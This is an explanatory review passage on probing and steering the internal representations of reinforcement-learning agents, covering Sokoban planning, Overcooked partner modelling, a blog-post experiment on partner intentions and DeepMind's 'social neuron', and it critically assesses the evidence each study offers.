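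Each of the three layers of the agent's recurrent network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Linear probes used these numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both kinds did far better than probes fitted to the raw board, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict the agent's future moves. The capture-the-flag study includes no such comparison with the agent's raw input.

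The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed levels where the agent could take a short or long route to the boxes and normally took the short one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. In a second set of levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route to its target.

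An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five trained probes or five sets of random vectors scaled to a similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
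| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses what the probes decode, because a merely confused agent would be unlikely to complete the level by the intended route. In the published examples, the whole decoded plan changed along with the behaviour, which suggests that the agent had made a new plan rather than only avoiding certain squares. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs in eight orientations, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests.

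The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and some worked much better than others. For the agent's route in the third layer, their success rates averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Since there were only five results, these figures imply that at least one set of random vectors succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels, though Bush and colleagues do not make this calculation. An experimenter who tried only one random vector could therefore get a very misleading comparison. Perhaps random vectors worked so often because a push in any of many directions is enough to turn the agent away from the short route.

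The decoded plans are about the agent's own moves and how those moves affect boxes. To test knowledge of another agent in the same way, an experimenter would first have to find where the network represents a fact about that agent.

### What agents remember about their partners

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* decoded facts about a partner from the memory of its Overcooked agents. At each step, the learning agent could tell its partner to prepare ingredients or serve soup, and partners differed in how quickly they could do each job. At the start of an episode, probes predicted these speeds no better from the agent's memory than from random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent interacted with the partner.

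It rose much less for an agent that trained with the same range of partners but could not assign their jobs. That agent's memory contained less information about the partner's speeds than the memory of an agent trained with just one partner, so training with many partners was not enough to make the speeds easier to decode. They were easiest to decode in the agent that could use them to assign jobs, which suggests that it did use them. But an agent that assigns jobs may also see its partner try both jobs, which would give it better evidence of the partner's speeds.

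When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through an episode, the agent began to assign the new partner mostly to the other job, and soup production increased again. The agent's memory states moved towards those it normally had with that kind of partner. However, the experiment did not alter the memory directly, so the agent's new observations could have changed its memory and its decisions separately.

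Changing the agent's memory would separate these explanations. The paper suggests, as future work, starting an agent with its memory from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner and comparing it with an agent that starts afresh. A stricter test would use the agent's memory from an episode with a partner who had the opposite strengths. If the agent then gave its new partner the wrong job at first, it would be acting on what it had stored about the earlier partner. Because the transplanted memory would also carry information about the kitchen and the agent's own position, the test would need a comparison transplant from an episode with a different partner who had the same strengths as the new one.

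Other recent papers study agents' predictions about other agents without altering those predictions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving agents for predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has an Overcooked agent predict the next state of the kitchen, then infers the partner's expected move from the partner's predicted change in position. It uses the accuracy of these inferred moves as a proxy for what the agent has learned about its partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the agent explicitly predicts the locations and actions of partners it can't see.

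Explicit predictions are easier to score because they need no probe, but their accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses them. If a network passes a prediction to the part that selects actions, an experimenter could replace the prediction with a false one and see what the agent does.

### An attempt to change a belief about a partner

Calvin Cao's *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to apply Bush and colleagues' method to a partner's goal. It is an informal blog post about a small project and gives no results from repeated training runs.

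Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and travel through three corridors to goals at the top. Each knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide in a bottleneck. Cao trained probes on one agent's recurrent state to predict which corridor its partner was aiming for.

The probes' scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to each corridor. For one corridor,

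F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the probe's predictions of that corridor that are correct, and *R* is the share of actual cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the three corridors. It was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about what guessing would give, and reached 0.903 by step five.

The agent's state clearly came to contain information about where its partner was going. But that information may have been no more than the partner's position. If the grid is seven squares high, five steps are nearly enough to cross it, so by then many partners may already have been in their corridors. Cao reports no probe fitted to the current observation alone, which would have helped to separate an inferred intention from a visible position. (This is an inference from the size of the grid.)

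Cao then scaled the probe's weight vector to match the size of the agent's state and added it to that state during an episode. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term course did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. Given how much the effects of random vectors varied in the Sokoban study, this is little evidence of a specific effect.

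Cao suggests that although the probe finds a direction that predicts the partner's corridor well, the part of the network that selects actions may respond to a different direction. Information about the partner may be spread thinly across the state's 2,016 numbers, which pass through nonlinear steps before the network compresses them to 256. Cao also suggests that a choice of corridor is further removed from the network's immediate computations than the single moves decoded in Sokoban.

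He warns that both agents used the same weights, so the decoded intention could be a product of the shared network rather than something the agent inferred by watching. Sharing weights doesn't give one agent access to the other's state, and the chance-level score at the start suggests that the agent didn't already have information about its partner's goal. But a partner with the same network behaves as the agent would in its place, which may make it unusually easy to predict. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also shared weights, so the same problem would apply to probes for their teammates' intentions. Pairing the agent with a separately trained partner would show whether the result depends on this similarity.

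Cao next tried Overcooked, using ready-made agents whose network compressed a 5-by-5 view of the kitchen into 64 numbers. When he added the direction for "dish" to one agent's state, the team's score fell by 20 points. He could not work out why, because the compressed state had no separate place for each square, so he could not specify where the dish was or who was holding it. A lower score alone doesn't meet Harding's second condition, since general disruption could also lower it, and Cao reports no random comparison for this test.

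### Why a failed intervention does not show that a fact is unused

A small example shows how Cao's geometric explanation could be right. Suppose two numbers in the agent's state both encode its partner's direction, −1 for left and +1 for right, but the agent's choice of action depends only on the first. If the second is less noisy, a probe will rely mostly on the second, perhaps with a weight of 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second.

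The state is (−1, −1), so both numbers indicate "left". A push of length 2 in the probe's direction changes it to about (−0.80, 0.99). The probe now predicts "right", but the first number is still negative and the agent continues to act as if its partner were going left. The intervention fails even though the agent uses its record of the partner.

Harding calls such cases false negatives. To avoid them, an intervention should change the predictions of every plausible probe. Nobody can check them all, so Harding suggests fitting several. Another technique sets randomly chosen parts of the state to zero while fitting a probe. The probe in the example could then no longer depend on the second number alone and would have to use the first more.

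An experimenter can also measure how well the probe's direction matches the one that affects the agent's actions. If *f* is the quantity that determines an action and ∇*f* is the direction in which it rises fastest, a small push changes it by about

Δ*f* ≈ *α* ‖∇*f*‖ cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between ∇*f* and the probe's direction. At 87 degrees, the push has only about a twentieth of the effect of an equally large push in the best direction. Cao reports no such measurement, so his explanation remains a conjecture.

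Two probes can differ considerably and still have much the same effect when used to change what a network represents. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on variants of the board game Othello. A probe for the standard game could alter the network's record of the board in another variant about as well as that variant's own probe, although the two probes were only moderately similar.

Even a change in the right direction may not last. Cao seems to have made his change at a single step, while Bush and colleagues repeated most of theirs at every step. If a network retains 80% of a change from one step to the next, about a third remains after five steps. Cao's agent could also keep watching its partner, so new observations may have corrected the false belief.

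The situation matters as well. An agent whose own goal is at the end of the left-hand corridor has to get there wherever its partner is going. Believing that the partner was heading for the same corridor might make it wait for a moment, but would not necessarily change its route. A better test would use moments when the agent's best action depended on its partner's goal. (These explanations follow from the design of the experiment; Cao does not propose them.)

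*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used directions from probes to alter language models' internal beliefs about the games they were playing. This had consistent but limited effects on their actions. The paper concludes that the models' beliefs influence what they do, but that the models underuse them. Imprecise directions could partly explain the limited effects, because an imprecise intervention has a small effect even if the model relies heavily on the belief.

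### Units tied to another player's presence

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, found a unit tied to another player in agents trained at Google DeepMind. The agents had to visit a set of spheres in an order they did not know. An expert bot, which knew the order, was sometimes present but could leave during an episode, so an agent did best by following it and remembering the route.

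The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the agent's memory whether the expert was present. Using it, they found a unit whose activity changed sharply when the expert left, which they named the "social neuron". In the earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the classifier weighted each of the memory's 512 units by importance. Units with weights above 0.05 counted as social neurons, and these accounted for more than 90% of the total weight.

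The researchers trained the agents to predict the other player's relative position as well as to earn reward. Agents trained without the prediction task had no unit above the threshold, and the classifier could not reliably detect the expert's presence from their memory. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents had no such task, so their flag units are better evidence of what agents can learn about others without one.

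The researchers describe two "causal interventions". In one, they replaced the activity of the social neurons with random values, and in the other they replaced the activity of all the remaining units. They then measured the classifier's accuracy. But these changes applied to recorded states that they fed to the classifier, not to the state of an agent during play. They show which units the classifier needed but, as with the capture-the-flag units, not whether the agent used them. (This is an inference from the published method.)

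A separate experiment shows that the agents did use what the expert showed them. Each set of spheres had two correct routes, one the reverse of the other. The expert demonstrated one, and in 1,000 trials every complete circuit the agent made went in the demonstrated direction. In another test, the expert followed an incorrect route and then left, and the agent kept following that route.

That persistence comes close to meeting Harding's third condition, because the agent retained something false and acted on it. But it may have retained information about the route rather than about the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the agents remembered a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres.

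To test whether the social neuron affects behaviour, an experimenter could hold it at its "expert absent" value while the expert is still present. If the agent relies on this signal to decide whether to follow, it should stop following and continue from memory. Equally large changes to other units should not have that effect. The test would be clearest just after the expert changes direction, when following it and continuing from memory would take the agent to different spheres.
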